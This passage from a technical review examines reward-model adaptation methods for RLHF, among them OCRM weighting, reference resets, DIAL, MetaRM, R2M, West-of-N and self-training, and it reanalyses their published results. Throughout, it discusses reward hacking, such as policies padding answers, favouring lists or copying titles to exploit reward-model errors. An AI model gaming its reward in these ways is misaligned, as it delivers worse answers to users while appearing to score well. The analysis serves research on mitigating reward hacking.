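The language-model experiments set the exponent η to 0.001, which makes the weights nearly equal. The exponent alone turns a weight of 22,000 into 1.01, and including the relative weighting reduces that to 1.002. A pair that has become 22,000 times less probable gets 0.99. A pair the policy might produce now therefore has only about 1% more influence on the reward model than one it has almost stopped producing.

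Much greater drift would widen the range of weights only modestly. A pair with a log-ratio of −160, or 80 nats per response, would still have a weight of 0.85. Flattening solves the variance problem, but only by removing nearly all of the correction. At a drift of 5 nats per response, the effective sample size is within about six pairs of the full 278,496.

The appendix describes the exponent as roughly taking the geometric mean of the per-token probability ratios, for answers of 106 tokens. A true geometric mean would need an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is nine times the exponent used. Even that would reduce 22,000 to only 1.10.

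If the weights mattered, stronger weighting should change the result in some regular way. Ackermann and colleagues tried several exponents on the weights, using two-stage OCRM without relative weighting. The win rate was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. These results show no trend across a thirtyfold range, and the differences between them are about as large as the variation between seeds. The comparison lacks the only run that could isolate the effect of weighting, one with an exponent of zero, which would retrain the reward model on equally weighted pairs and keep everything else the same.

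The ablation on Pythia 1B separates some of the other changes, though again with one seed:

| Training method | Win rate | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with moved KL reference, old reward model | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, 2 stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, 3 stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference alone adds 7.9 points. Ackermann and colleagues do not state how long that run lasted, so it's unclear which version of OCRM to compare it with. If the run used 200,000 responses, the right comparison is the two-stage version, which gains 9.0 points in total, 1.1 of them from new reward models. If it used 300,000, the right comparison is the three-stage version, which gains 12.1 points in total, 4.2 of them from new reward models.

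Even those 1.1 or 4.2 points can't all be credited to weighting. OCRM also replaces the reward model at each stage, and a model retrained with equal weights might bring the same benefit simply because it is a different network. The weights were between 0.99 and 1.002, so that seems the likelier explanation for whatever part of the difference is real. The experiments support OCRM as a whole, but they give no good evidence that importance weighting repairs a language model's reward model. They measure agreement with the gold reward only in the toy problem, so how much of that agreement weighting recovers for a language model is unknown.

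Ackermann and colleagues also found that retraining after every 100,000 responses gave better policies than retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000. This fits poorly with the weighting explanation, because more frequent retraining should help if outdated weights were holding training back. The researchers suspect the value network, which is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses after each reset.

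### Later tests of the moved reference

Moving the KL reference can be a method on its own. Ackermann and colleagues note that ProRL, published at about the same time as OCRM, does this and calls it a reference reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) then tested resets on the TL;DR task with the same gold model and a fixed reward model. Resets raised GRPO's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, more than OCRM had reached with PPO, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, about level with OCRM's 75.4%. A weaker KL penalty without resets could not match these win rates, although resets need many more training steps.

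On AlpacaFarm, resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty for two of three model sizes and gained half a point for the third, similar to OCRM's small gains there. The exception is Qwen 1.5B on summaries, where the win rate was 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without them, while OCRM raised PPO's win rate from 80.5% to 89.6%. Retraining the reward model may have helped here, but the two experiments used different algorithms and settings.

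The 2026 experiments also suggest why resets work. The researchers had the gold model label pairs from the current policy and measured the frozen reward model's loss on them. After each reset, the policy's score rose quickly and then levelled off. With further training, the policy settled where small changes to its parameters barely changed its score, and the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs fell. Because the reward model was frozen, its loss fell only because the policy had moved to responses that the reward model judged more accurately. This could also explain why OCRM did best with long stages, since the improvement comes only after the score has levelled off.

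In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) later reran OCRM itself, again with Pythia 1B on summaries. In a single run, a variant of GRPO finished at 21.0% without OCRM and 57.6% with it. The gap is large because the baseline collapsed during training. It had peaked at 55.8%, so stopping it early would have done nearly as well as using OCRM. The two versions of OCRM may also differ, because Ono and colleagues describe it as retraining the reward model on the policy's own completions, while the original method uses only the old pairs.

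Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO, does not change the reward model and reached a win rate of 60.0%. It reduces the influence of responses for which a small change in the reward model's last layer would turn a reward into a penalty or the reverse. Adding OCRM raised the win rate to 62.3%, again with one seed. They measured gold agreement during policy training, though not for OCRM. Agreement averaged 52.9% with the GRPO variant, barely above chance, and 62.8% with SignCert-PO at its best setting, even though both policies trained against a frozen reward model. A more cautious setting raised agreement to 64.6% but lowered the win rate to 53.4%, because the policy had learned less.

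## Can a reward model learn from outputs that nobody has ranked?

Reweighting uses only the old responses, but a reward model can also train on unranked responses from the current policy. This is possible because the model has two parts. A large network turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and a small final layer, the reward head, turns the embedding into a score. The model still learns what people prefer from the old comparisons, while training on the unranked responses changes the embeddings.

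A reward model can learn very well from unranked outputs when the new texts have similar content in a different form. In one test, a reward model trained on English comparisons gained about 90% of the accuracy that Korean labels would have added. The evidence for policies in training is much weaker, consisting mostly of higher win rates. None of the experiments measured how often an adapted reward model agreed with gold labels on the policy's own samples.

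### Two answers as two views of one prompt

Lang and colleagues call their method RLP-UML, for reward learning on policy with unsupervised multi-view learning. It has five steps:

1. Train a reward model and a policy in the usual way.
2. Sample ten responses from the policy for each of 20,000 unlabeled prompts.
3. Take two responses to the same prompt and compute the reward model's embedding of each. Two small networks turn each embedding into the mean and spread of a normal distribution, which serves as a compressed representation of that response.
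4. Retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, with an extra loss on the pairs of representations.
5. Train a new policy against the retrained reward model, starting again from the SFT model.

The extra loss is the multi-view information bottleneck:

$$L_M = -I(z_1; z_2) + D_{\text{SKL}}\big(p(z \mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z \mid v_2)\big)$$

The views $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the prompt with the first response and the prompt with the second, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their representations. The first term contains the mutual information between $z_1$ and $z_2$, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Training raises it, so the representations keep what the two views share. The second term is the KL divergence between the two distributions, averaged over both directions. Training lowers it, which removes what only one view contains. For example, two one-dimensional normal distributions with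 a standard deviation of 1 have a divergence of 2 when their means are 2 apart and 0.5 when their means are 1 apart.

The retrained reward model minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus half of $L_M$. On AlpacaFarm's 805 test instructions, the simulated win rate was 49.1%, compared with 46.8% for PPO. With human labels and human judges, it was 56.5%, compared with 55.1%. The simulated gain is about 19 instructions, and each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The PPO figures come from the original AlpacaFarm experiments, not a new run.

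An ablation replaced $L_M$ with other losses. Keeping only the first term gave 48.1%, so removing view-specific information added one point, or about eight instructions. A contrastive loss built on the same pairs gave 48.2%. A loss that preserved as much information as possible about each single response gave 44.4%, which is below PPO. No run retrained the reward model without an extra loss, so retraining alone might account for part of the gain.

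### What the two answers do not share

The theory behind the loss comes from Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*. Their motivating example is two photographs of one object from different angles. Either photograph is enough to identify the object, so a representation can safely drop details that appear in only one of them. They call this condition mutual redundancy. For a label $t$, it requires

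$$I(t; v_1 \mid v_2) = I(t; v_2 \mid v_1) = 0$$

If the second view adds no information about the label once you have seen the first, and vice versa, then a representation that keeps everything the views share predicts the label as well as both views together.

Two answers to one prompt don't meet this condition, because reading one doesn't settle how good the other is. The prompt is the only thing they are sure to share, and it can't help rank them. If training made the two answers' embeddings identical, the reward model would give them the same score and predict a 50% preference for every pair.

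Lang and colleagues' own results show that such answers differ in quality. Picking the highest-scoring of several SFT responses raised the win rate from 36.7% to 45.0%, which could not have happened if the responses had been equally good. Their companion method, RLP-SPG, ranks answers to the same prompt and did slightly better than RLP-UML.

The extra loss probably does less damage than its premise suggests. The old comparisons still push good and bad answers apart during training. The loss also acts on the output of the two small networks, which could discard information about quality while the reward model's own embedding keeps it. The original reward model agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator on 56% of pairs of policy samples. The team reports no such figure for the retrained model, so it is hard to tell what the loss changes. In the team's published example, the SFT and PPO answers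 about clothes drawers are single sentences, while the RLP-UML answer is a bulleted list that assigns "sweaters, sweaters, and jackets" to one drawer. One example proves little, but this one suggests that a bias towards lists could survive retraining.

Federici and colleagues also make views by altering a single input without changing its label, which suits a reward model better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that adding SimCSE to reward-model training produced slightly better policies. SimCSE usually makes its two views by running the same text through the network twice with different units switched off at random, so both views have the same quality.

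### Pushing the scores apart

MetaRM, introduced in the same report, makes nearly the opposite assumption, that a reward model should distinguish between answers to the same prompt. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at different stages of PPO and found that the differences between their scores varied less at later stages. They read this as a failing of the reward model, but the same pattern would appear if the policy's answers had become more alike.

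For $k$ responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to one prompt, they measure the spread of scores as

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2} \sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r(x,s_i) - r(x,s_j)|\big)$$

Each training step then has three parts:

1. Compute $J$ on unlabeled policy samples and take a trial step that raises it, from parameters $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + \eta \nabla J$.
2. Compute the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on old comparisons at $\theta'$.
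3. Go back to $\theta$ and apply that gradient there.

Dou and colleagues say that the reward model learns more from old pairs that also help it separate the new responses, but with the Bradley-Terry loss, the effect is closer to the reverse. Suppose two old pairs each have a gap of 0.8 in favor of the chosen response, so that each affects the scores with a strength of σ(−0.8), or 0.31. If the trial step widens one gap to 1.2 and narrows the other to 0.4, their strengths become 0.23 and 0.40. The training step therefore concentrates on the pair whose gap shrank when the trial step spread the scores. That could still be useful, because it discourages spreading scores in ways that contradict human labels.

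After MetaRM training, scores for policy samples spread out more, while accuracy on held-out old comparisons stayed about the same. The wider spread is not evidence of higher gold agreement, because $J$ uses absolute differences. $J$ rises when two scores move apart, regardless of which response scores higher, and doubling every score raises it without changing any ranking.

Dou and colleagues repeated the cycle of retraining the reward model and the policy, using Llama 2 7B and 100 test prompts per task. Each cell in the table gives two percentages of wins over the SFT model, the first judged by GPT-4 and the second by people.

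| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 44 / 48 | 65 / 63 | 69 / 72 | 64 / 68 | – |
| Helpful dialogue | 39 / 44 | 62 / 65 | 73 / 69 | 67 / 65 | – |
| Summaries | 51 / 54 | 55 / 57 | 67 / 63 | 78 / 77 | 72 / 69 |

The best round also beat ordinary PPO. In GPT-4's comparisons of summaries, for instance, it won on 62 prompts and lost on 31. However, the best round followed two or three earlier ones, while the PPO baseline appears to have had only one round, so extra training could explain part of the difference.

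Wins fell in the last round on all three tasks and with both kinds of judge. Each drop is within the margin of error for 100 prompts, but the pattern looks like overoptimization because the reward model's score kept rising in round 4 of the dialogue runs. The team still needed GPT-4 or human judges to tell when to stop.

### Making new responses look like old ones

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, David Wu and Sanjiban Choudhury present DIAL, a method that changes the embeddings so that unlabeled texts occupy the same region as labeled ones. It then relies on the reward head to score both correctly.

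DIAL adds a second small network, the critic head, which estimates how far apart the two groups of embeddings are. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one group would have to move to match the other. If old embeddings lie at 0 and 1 on a line and new ones at 3 and 4, the distance is 3. The critic gives each embedding a number, and training maximizes the gap between the two groups' averages:

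$$W_1 = \max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[d(e)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[d(e)]$$

Here $e$ is an embedding, and $d$ may change by at most one unit per unit of distance between embeddings. A penalty on the critic's gradient approximately enforces that limit. In each round, the critic first updates its distance estimate. The main network then changes the embeddings to reduce that estimate, while the Bradley-Terry loss on old comparisons keeps chosen and rejected responses apart.

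Wu and Choudhury give a bound on the error for the new texts:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + 2 K L_\sigma\, W_1(\mu_{\text{old}}, \mu_{\text{new}}), \qquad L_\sigma = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The error $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong response in a pair, and $K$ limits how fast the score can change between nearby texts. If the old error were 25%, $K$ were 1 and the distance were 0.2, the new error would be at most 35%.

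The bound also needs the assumption that nearby texts have the same order of preference, because the proof leaves out which response people prefer. Suppose two old responses lie at 0 and 1, and people prefer the one at 1. Two new responses lie at 0.01 and 1.01, but people prefer the one at 0.01. If the score equals the position, the old error is 27% and the bound allows a new error of 27.4%, but the actual new error is 73%. Unlabeled data cannot confirm that the assumption holds.

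Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that this kind of failure is possible. Their example is a task in which the reward model must pick the odd one out of five foods. The labeled lists contain four fruits and one vegetable, while the unlabeled lists contain four vegetables and one fruit. Training could align the embeddings of fruits with those of vegetables and still produce the rule "not fruit", which is right for every labeled list and wrong for every unlabeled one. They suggest more varied unlabeled data as a remedy. In their actual odd-one-out tests, which drew the odd item from several categories, DIAL raised average accuracy from 32% to 56%, compared with 20% for guessing.

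The same thing could happen with a policy. Suppose half of the old responses are good and half of the new ones contain an exploit. Matching the exploits to the good old responses aligns the two groups just as well as matching them to the bad ones. Because of a general limit of domain adaptation, matching causes problems even when the policy has really improved. If 50% of the old responses are good and 80% of the new ones are, a perfect match has to pair some good new responses with bad old ones.

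### How much DIAL recovers

DIAL's experiments include reward models trained on real labels for the new texts, so recovered shares can be calculated. The table gives accuracy in every row except the last, which gives correlation with human essay grades.

| Labeled data → new texts | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, legal advice | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
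| English → Thai, legal advice | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Formal → informal, legal advice | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Formal → informal, simple explanations | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Ten examples → full safety dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.49 |
| Essay fragments → long essays | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 0.18 |

The shares are highest for changes of form. The Korean and Thai texts are machine translations of posts from the same Reddit forums, so there is a correct way to line up the two sets of embeddings. Judging essays of 200 to 600 words involves questions that don't arise with fragments of 10 to 100 words, such as whether the argument holds together. A policy that learns to pad its answers or invent details also changes the content of its writing, so the essay result may be the better guide to policy drift.

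The share of the gap that DIAL closes also depends on which model it is compared with. A developer who bought new labels would normally keep the old ones, and a Thai reward model trained on both sets reached 0.72. Compared with that model, DIAL closes a third of the gap instead of all of it. For Korean, the share is 0.89 with either comparison.

On the essays, DIAL barely beat a baseline trained only on the fragments, with an added loss for imitating the preferred ones. The baseline reached a correlation of 0.567, and its rank correlation was slightly higher than DIAL's (0.562 compared with 0.556). Most of the small gain therefore did not require unlabeled essays.

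### DIAL during policy training

Wu and Choudhury also tested DIAL inside PPO. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 227 training prompts were borderline requests such as how to kill a Python process, which sounds violent but which a model should answer. A larger Llama model classified each response as complying or refusing, and the true reward was how often the policy made the right choice. After each of 20 passes through the prompts, the policy generated one new response per prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses.

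Over three seeds, with the same number of PPO steps, the true reward rose faster with the adapted reward model than with a frozen one and ended higher on held-out prompts. However, the adapted model also received extra training on the old comparisons, and no baseline received that training without the critic. The test also covers only one binary decision. It doesn't show whether DIAL would correct a preference for padding, flattery or confidently stated fabrications, or whether the adapted reward model ranked the policy's samples more accurately.

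### Unlabeled text from other sources

Unlabeled responses may also help a reward model even if they don match the current policy's outputs. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model to write two responses to each prompt, using 400,000 pairs with the preference labels removed. They then fine-tuned it on labeled comparisons to pick the better response. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than a standard reward model and 5.1 points higher than a generative one. These gains also include the effect of label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain of each label.

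Learning to predict new text is a less reliable way to adapt to it. One of DIAL's baselines did this with unlabeled target texts. On legal advice, its accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.64 in Korean but fell from 0.63 to 0.56 in Thai.

*PerSPL* (2026) tested whether unlabeled responses still help when they come from different language models than the labeled ones. The experiment flipped 20% of the labels to leave room for improvement and compared the method with a matched model trained only on labeled data, over ten seeds. The unlabeled responses still helped when all of them came from language models missing from the labeled data. This is encouraging for ordinary distribution shift, but those language models had not been trained against the reward model, so their responses had not been selected to exploit its mistakes.

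A regularizer that uses no new samples would be a useful control for all of these methods. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) proposes one, called ANCHOR, for reward models trained on a weaker model's labels. It penalizes movement of the reward model's internal representations away from those of a frozen pretrained copy, to preserve general features that training on one kind of data might erase.

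### Reading the policy's hidden states

R2M, short for Real-Time Aligned Reward Model, gives the reward head information from inside the policy. A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it reads or writes. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed these numbers to the reward model as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, and R2M saves its last-layer hidden states.
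2. A cross-attention module selects and combines the parts of those states most relevant to the reward model's own embedding.
3. R2M mixes the result with the original embedding. The policy's share starts at zero and rises to 30% or 40%, depending on the experiment, before the run is half over.
4. The reward head scores the mixture, and the policy trains on the scores.
5. The cross-attention module and reward head then train on the same responses, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen.

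Step 5 uses preferences even though no human ranks the responses. For each prompt, R2M labels the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest-scoring one and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. The new parts therefore learn from the reward model's own pseudo-labels.

A second loss, with a weight of 30%, is meant to widen the gaps between scores when a group's responses become similar. It rescales each group's scores to the same standard deviation, converts them into probabilities, and penalizes an even distribution. Because of the rescaling, scores of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same loss as 10, 20 and 30. The loss can therefore favor groups in which one response stands out, but it doesn't fall when all the gaps grow in proportion.

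Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the others in its group. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark whose length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
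|---|---|---|
| RLOO, frozen reward model | 28.4% | 2,186 |
| RLOO, head retrained without hidden states | 31.0% | 2,150 |
| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% | 2,276 |
| R2M without the pseudo-label loss | 31.5% | 2,116 |
| R2M without the second loss | 32.3% | 2,191 |
| R2M | 34.5% | 2,011 |

Retraining the head without hidden states produced 2.6 points of the 6.1-point gain. In a test on summaries, that simpler update lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while full R2M raised it to 81.6%. The hidden states clearly carry useful information, but they may help by providing a second language model's representation of the response rather than information about how the policy has changed. A run with hidden states from the frozen SFT model would separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues do not report one. Their theorem doesn't settle the question either, because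 its upper limits on the reward error with and without hidden states contain the same term for distribution shift.

The reward model's accuracy also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, on 1,024 labeled test pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model can improve by training on its own labels because the best and worst of eight responses are usually easier to tell apart than two random ones. But the test pairs came from a fixed dataset, so they don't show how well R2M ranks what the policy writes after training.

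R2M's answers were shorter than RLOO's, so longer answers do not explain its higher win rate. Other exploits could persist or get stronger. If the policy produces a response that the reward model wrongly scores highest in its group, step 5 labels that response the winner and trains the head to prefer it even more.

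## Can a reward model label its own training data?

A reward model can score two new responses, label the higher-scoring one as preferred, and then train on that label as if a person had given it. Researchers call this self-training. It supplies labeled pairs from the current policy at almost no cost, but the labels come from the same model whose errors the developer wants to correct.

Training a reward model on every pair it has labeled itself helps little and can hurt slightly. Keeping only the pairs whose labels are most likely to be right works better, and in some experiments it raised accuracy on human comparisons by as much as extra human labels would have. Results for policies trained with these reward models are more mixed. Filtering also tends to keep errors that the reward model makes confidently and consistently, which include many exploits.

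### Labeling, filtering and retraining

Plain self-training has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the human comparisons.
2. Score pairs of unlabeled responses and mark the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred.
3. Keep only the pairs for which the predicted preference is confident.
4. Retrain on the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels, then return to step 2.

For an unlabeled pair, let $p = \sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ be the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response. With a confidence threshold $\tau$, the training loss is

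$$L = L_{\text{human}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{1}\big[\max(p, 1-p) > \tau\big]\, \log \max(p, 1-p)$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the confidence exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.4, the confidence is 0.69. A threshold of 0.8 drops this pair because it requires a score gap of more than ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A threshold of 0.99 requires a gap of more than 4.60.

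The pseudo-label turns a 69% preference into a definite win, so training pushes the two scores further apart in the direction they already differ. A label of 69% would match the reward model's prediction and leave it unchanged. Self-training therefore reinforces existing rankings, and accuracy improves only if the change also corrects the ranking of other pairs. A strict threshold lets through fewer mistakes, but each remaining pair also has less effect. The gradient on the score difference has a size of 0.01 at 99% confidence, compared with 0.31 at 69%.

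In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) used this method to train simulated robots, with short clips of behavior in place of text. They set the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. To get more training examples from each confident label, they computed the label on the full clips and trained on randomly cropped versions, assuming that cropping would not change which clip was better. On a walking task, the pseudo-labels also helped without cropping. Results on that task were similar for thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 but worse at 0.95.

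With SURF, a robot trained on 400 labeled comparisons learned to open a window as well as one trained on the true reward. An earlier method needed about 2,500 comparisons. SURF still needed new labels during training, which came from a scripted teacher. The teacher's answers always matched the true reward, so the experiment had no labeling noise.

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language, with a threshold of 0.8. The researchers trained on a fraction of the human and AI labels in a collection of public preference datasets, then added pseudo-labels for the rest over three rounds. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

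| Model and share of labels used | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, one quarter | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, one sixteenth | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Self-training closed 76% of the gap to full labeling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. The labeled and unlabeled pairs came from the same datasets, so these results show that self-training with a small number of labels can achieve most of the gain from full labeling when the new pairs resemble the old ones. They are not evidence that it can adapt a reward model to a changed policy.

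A third model, PairRM, started as a finished reward model and trained only on its own labels. Its average rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on the benchmark's harder chat questions fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. He and colleagues note that the easier chat questions favor long answers and the harder ones favor short answers, so self-training may have strengthened a preference for length. PairRM's accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. This gain is difficult to explain because a model that ranks safety pairs worse than chance should mostly reinforce its own mistakes, unless the pairs that passed the threshold were very different from the benchmark's.

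### Pairing the best and worst of many samples

A developer can also create pairs that are easy to label instead of filtering random ones. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson et al., 2024) sampled 64 responses to each prompt, ranked them with an existing reward model, and paired the best with the worst. R2M, which reads the policy's hidden states, builds its pseudo-labels in much the same way.

In their main test on Reddit summaries, the researchers trained a teacher reward model on half of the human comparisons. They then sampled new pairs of summaries from the SFT model for the prompts in the other half, and trained a student reward model on equal parts human labels and pseudo-labels. The table shows the student's accuracy on held-out human comparisons. It also shows how often a separate judge, trained on held-out human labels, rated the student's top choice out of 64 summaries above an ordinary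 SFT summary.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate of selected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Same, plus random self-labeled pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Same, plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Same, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pace and colleagues found that only the pairs of the best and worst responses improved accuracy, by up to 2.3 points across their experiments. Doubling the number of human labels added roughly one point. Part of the gain may come from the teacher reading both summaries together. This is often more accurate than scoring each summary separately, but standard reinforcement learning needs separate scores. The student only caught up with the teacher, whose accuracy on summaries was already 72.5%.

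Extreme pairs are easier to label because a large difference in score is less likely to be due to error alone. Under the noise model discussed earlier for gold agreement, a reward model that ranks 62% of random pairs correctly would rank about 90% of pairs correctly if each pair contained its highest- and lowest-scored responses out of 64.

The same selection also picks out the responses with the largest scoring errors. At 62% agreement, as calculated earlier, only 14% of the top response's lead over the average reflects better quality, and the rest is noise. The label is usually still right because the lowest-scoring response, which has a large error in the other direction, does tend to be worse. But the student also learns from whatever features made the top response score too high.

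An exploit makes this problem much worse. Suppose 2% of the policy's responses contain a habit that always gets the top score but makes the answer bad. Such a response appears in about 4% of random pairs. The chance that at least one of 64 samples contains the habit is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, so West-of-N would mark the exploit as the winner for that share of prompts.

Pace and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method, but its assumptions exclude this case. If the teacher's predicted preference is within $\epsilon$ of the true preference for every possible pair, then as the number of samples grows,

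$$P(\text{correct label}) \ge 1 - 2\epsilon$$

If the error $\epsilon$ is at most 0.1, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of the labels are right. The proof also assumes that some pair has a certain winner. If people would prefer an exploit over a normal answer 10% of the time but the teacher predicts 95%, that single pair raises $\epsilon$ to at least 0.85. The guaranteed accuracy is then negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

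The researchers expected that large values of N might cause this kind of failure, but saw no sign of it up to 64. Their main experiments sampled from the SFT model, which had little chance to develop exploits. They also sampled from policies after reinforcement learning and repeated the process. The student's gains on the old human comparisons shrank, but the summaries it selected improved further. This is encouraging evidence that the method can keep up with a changing policy for a few rounds. The method still needs human labels to train the teacher, and held-out human labels to choose checkpoints and set optional filters.

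### Using agreement among the policy's answers

RLP-SPG, short for reward learning on policy with synthetic preference generation, also uses agreement among the policy's own responses. Lang and colleagues introduced it alongside RLP-UML, their method for learning from unranked responses. The idea comes from work on reasoning, where the answer that a language model gives most often is more likely to be correct. The method works as follows:

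1. Sample ten responses to a prompt from the policy.
2. Group responses that mean the same thing. A separate language model checks whether each response in a pair follows from the other, a relation called mutual entailment.
3. Drop the prompt if the largest group contains fewer than five responses.
4. Take the highest-scoring response from the largest group as the winner and a random response from another group as the loser.
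5. Retrain the reward model on these pairs and the human comparisons, then train a new policy from the SFT model.

The method depends on the old labels, the entailment model, and the assumption that common answers are better. Lang and colleagues compared it with simpler ways to label pairs, measuring accuracy against AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator. Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 46.8%.

| Labeling method | Label accuracy | Policy's win rate |
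|---|---|---|
| Policy judges two responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| Reward model scores two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group wins, all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group wins, low-agreement prompts dropped | 59% | 50.2% |

Grouping alone did not beat the plain reward model. The improvement from 56% to 59% appeared only after the researchers dropped prompts with low agreement, and those prompts may have been harder to label. A fair comparison would also test the plain reward model on the remaining prompts. Scoring random pairs with the reward model, without any grouping, produced 2.1 of the 3.4 points gained in win rate.

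With human labels and human judges, RLP-SPG reached 57.4%, compared with 55.1% for PPO. It also won by 3 points on a set of 100 instructions and by 5 points on a set of 80, gains of only three or four instructions each. Its lead in all three comparisons is more informative than the size of any single gain.

Dropping low-agreement prompts also changes what the reward model can learn. The method kept requests to explain why the sky is blue, find synonyms for "tenacious" or state the main idea of a passage. It dropped requests to describe the reign of Charles II, suggest a fruit for a salad or write a short biography of a scientist. Good answers to open-ended requests can differ completely, so they rarely form a large group of matching answers. However, developers most need a learned reward model for these open-ended requests.

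Agreement can also mislead when the policy repeats a mistake. If seven of ten responses contain the same false claim, they may form the largest group. Reinforcement learning often makes a policy's answers more alike, which raises agreement whether or not the answers improve.

A later test on summaries did not reproduce the gains. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for RLP-SPG, so they wrote their own version, with a larger entailment model and a minimum group size of four. With Pythia 1B, its average win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, but the two are hard to distinguish given the 9.7-point spread between seeds noted earlier. The comparison also favored PPO, which trained on 300,000 generated responses instead of 200,000.

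In single runs with other models and tasks, RLP-SPG lost to PPO by 7.7 points on summaries with Qwen 1.5B, lost by 5.3 on AlpacaFarm's short instructions with Qwen, and won by 2.3 on the same instructions with Pythia. One published summary from the method copied most of the post's title almost word for word. Summaries that copy the title would entail one another, so they could easily form the largest group, but a single example can't show that this happened often.

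### Random and systematic label errors

Whether pseudo-labels with 59% accuracy are useful depends on which labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 pairs, 590 would have the correct winner.

If the 410 mistakes are random, correct labels outnumber wrong ones in any large group of similar pairs. For such a group, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 59% preference for the better response, which is a score gap of ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. This gap is smaller than it should be, but it has the correct sign, and more pairs make the estimate more reliable.

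Now suppose that every label favors the longer response, which is better in 590 of the 1,000 pairs. The label accuracy is again 59%, but a reward model can fit all the labels by scoring length alone, and more pairs labeled this way only strengthen that rule. If the policy then pads its answers until the longer one is better in only 40% of pairs, the reward model's gold agreement drops to 40%.

Pseudo-labels usually fall somewhere between these cases, but a reward model's mistakes usually come from features it has learned to score, such as length, lists or a confident tone, rather than being random. A student with a similar network can easily learn the same features. A confidence threshold doesn't solve this, because a strong bias also produces large score gaps.

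RLP-SPG's labels tended to favor longer responses. The winners averaged 510 characters and the losers 449. Some of that difference may reflect better answers, and Lang and colleagues describe the resulting policy's longer responses as more comprehensive. But in their example about clothes drawers, the policy listed ten drawers, including one for cleaning supplies and another for first-aid kits. The overall accuracy of 59% doesn't show whether the labels favored useful detail or padding. It would help to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the longer response won and pairs in which it lost.

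### Checking labels against earlier verdicts

Newer work applies self-training to generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. The critique varies between attempts, so the same model can reach different verdicts on the same pair. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to decide how far to trust a label, and combines it with a record of earlier labels.

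The model judges each pair eight times. A verdict $y_j$ is −1 if it favors the first response and 1 if it favors the second. The pseudo-label in round $n$ is the sign of the average current verdict plus the average of the earlier pseudo-labels:

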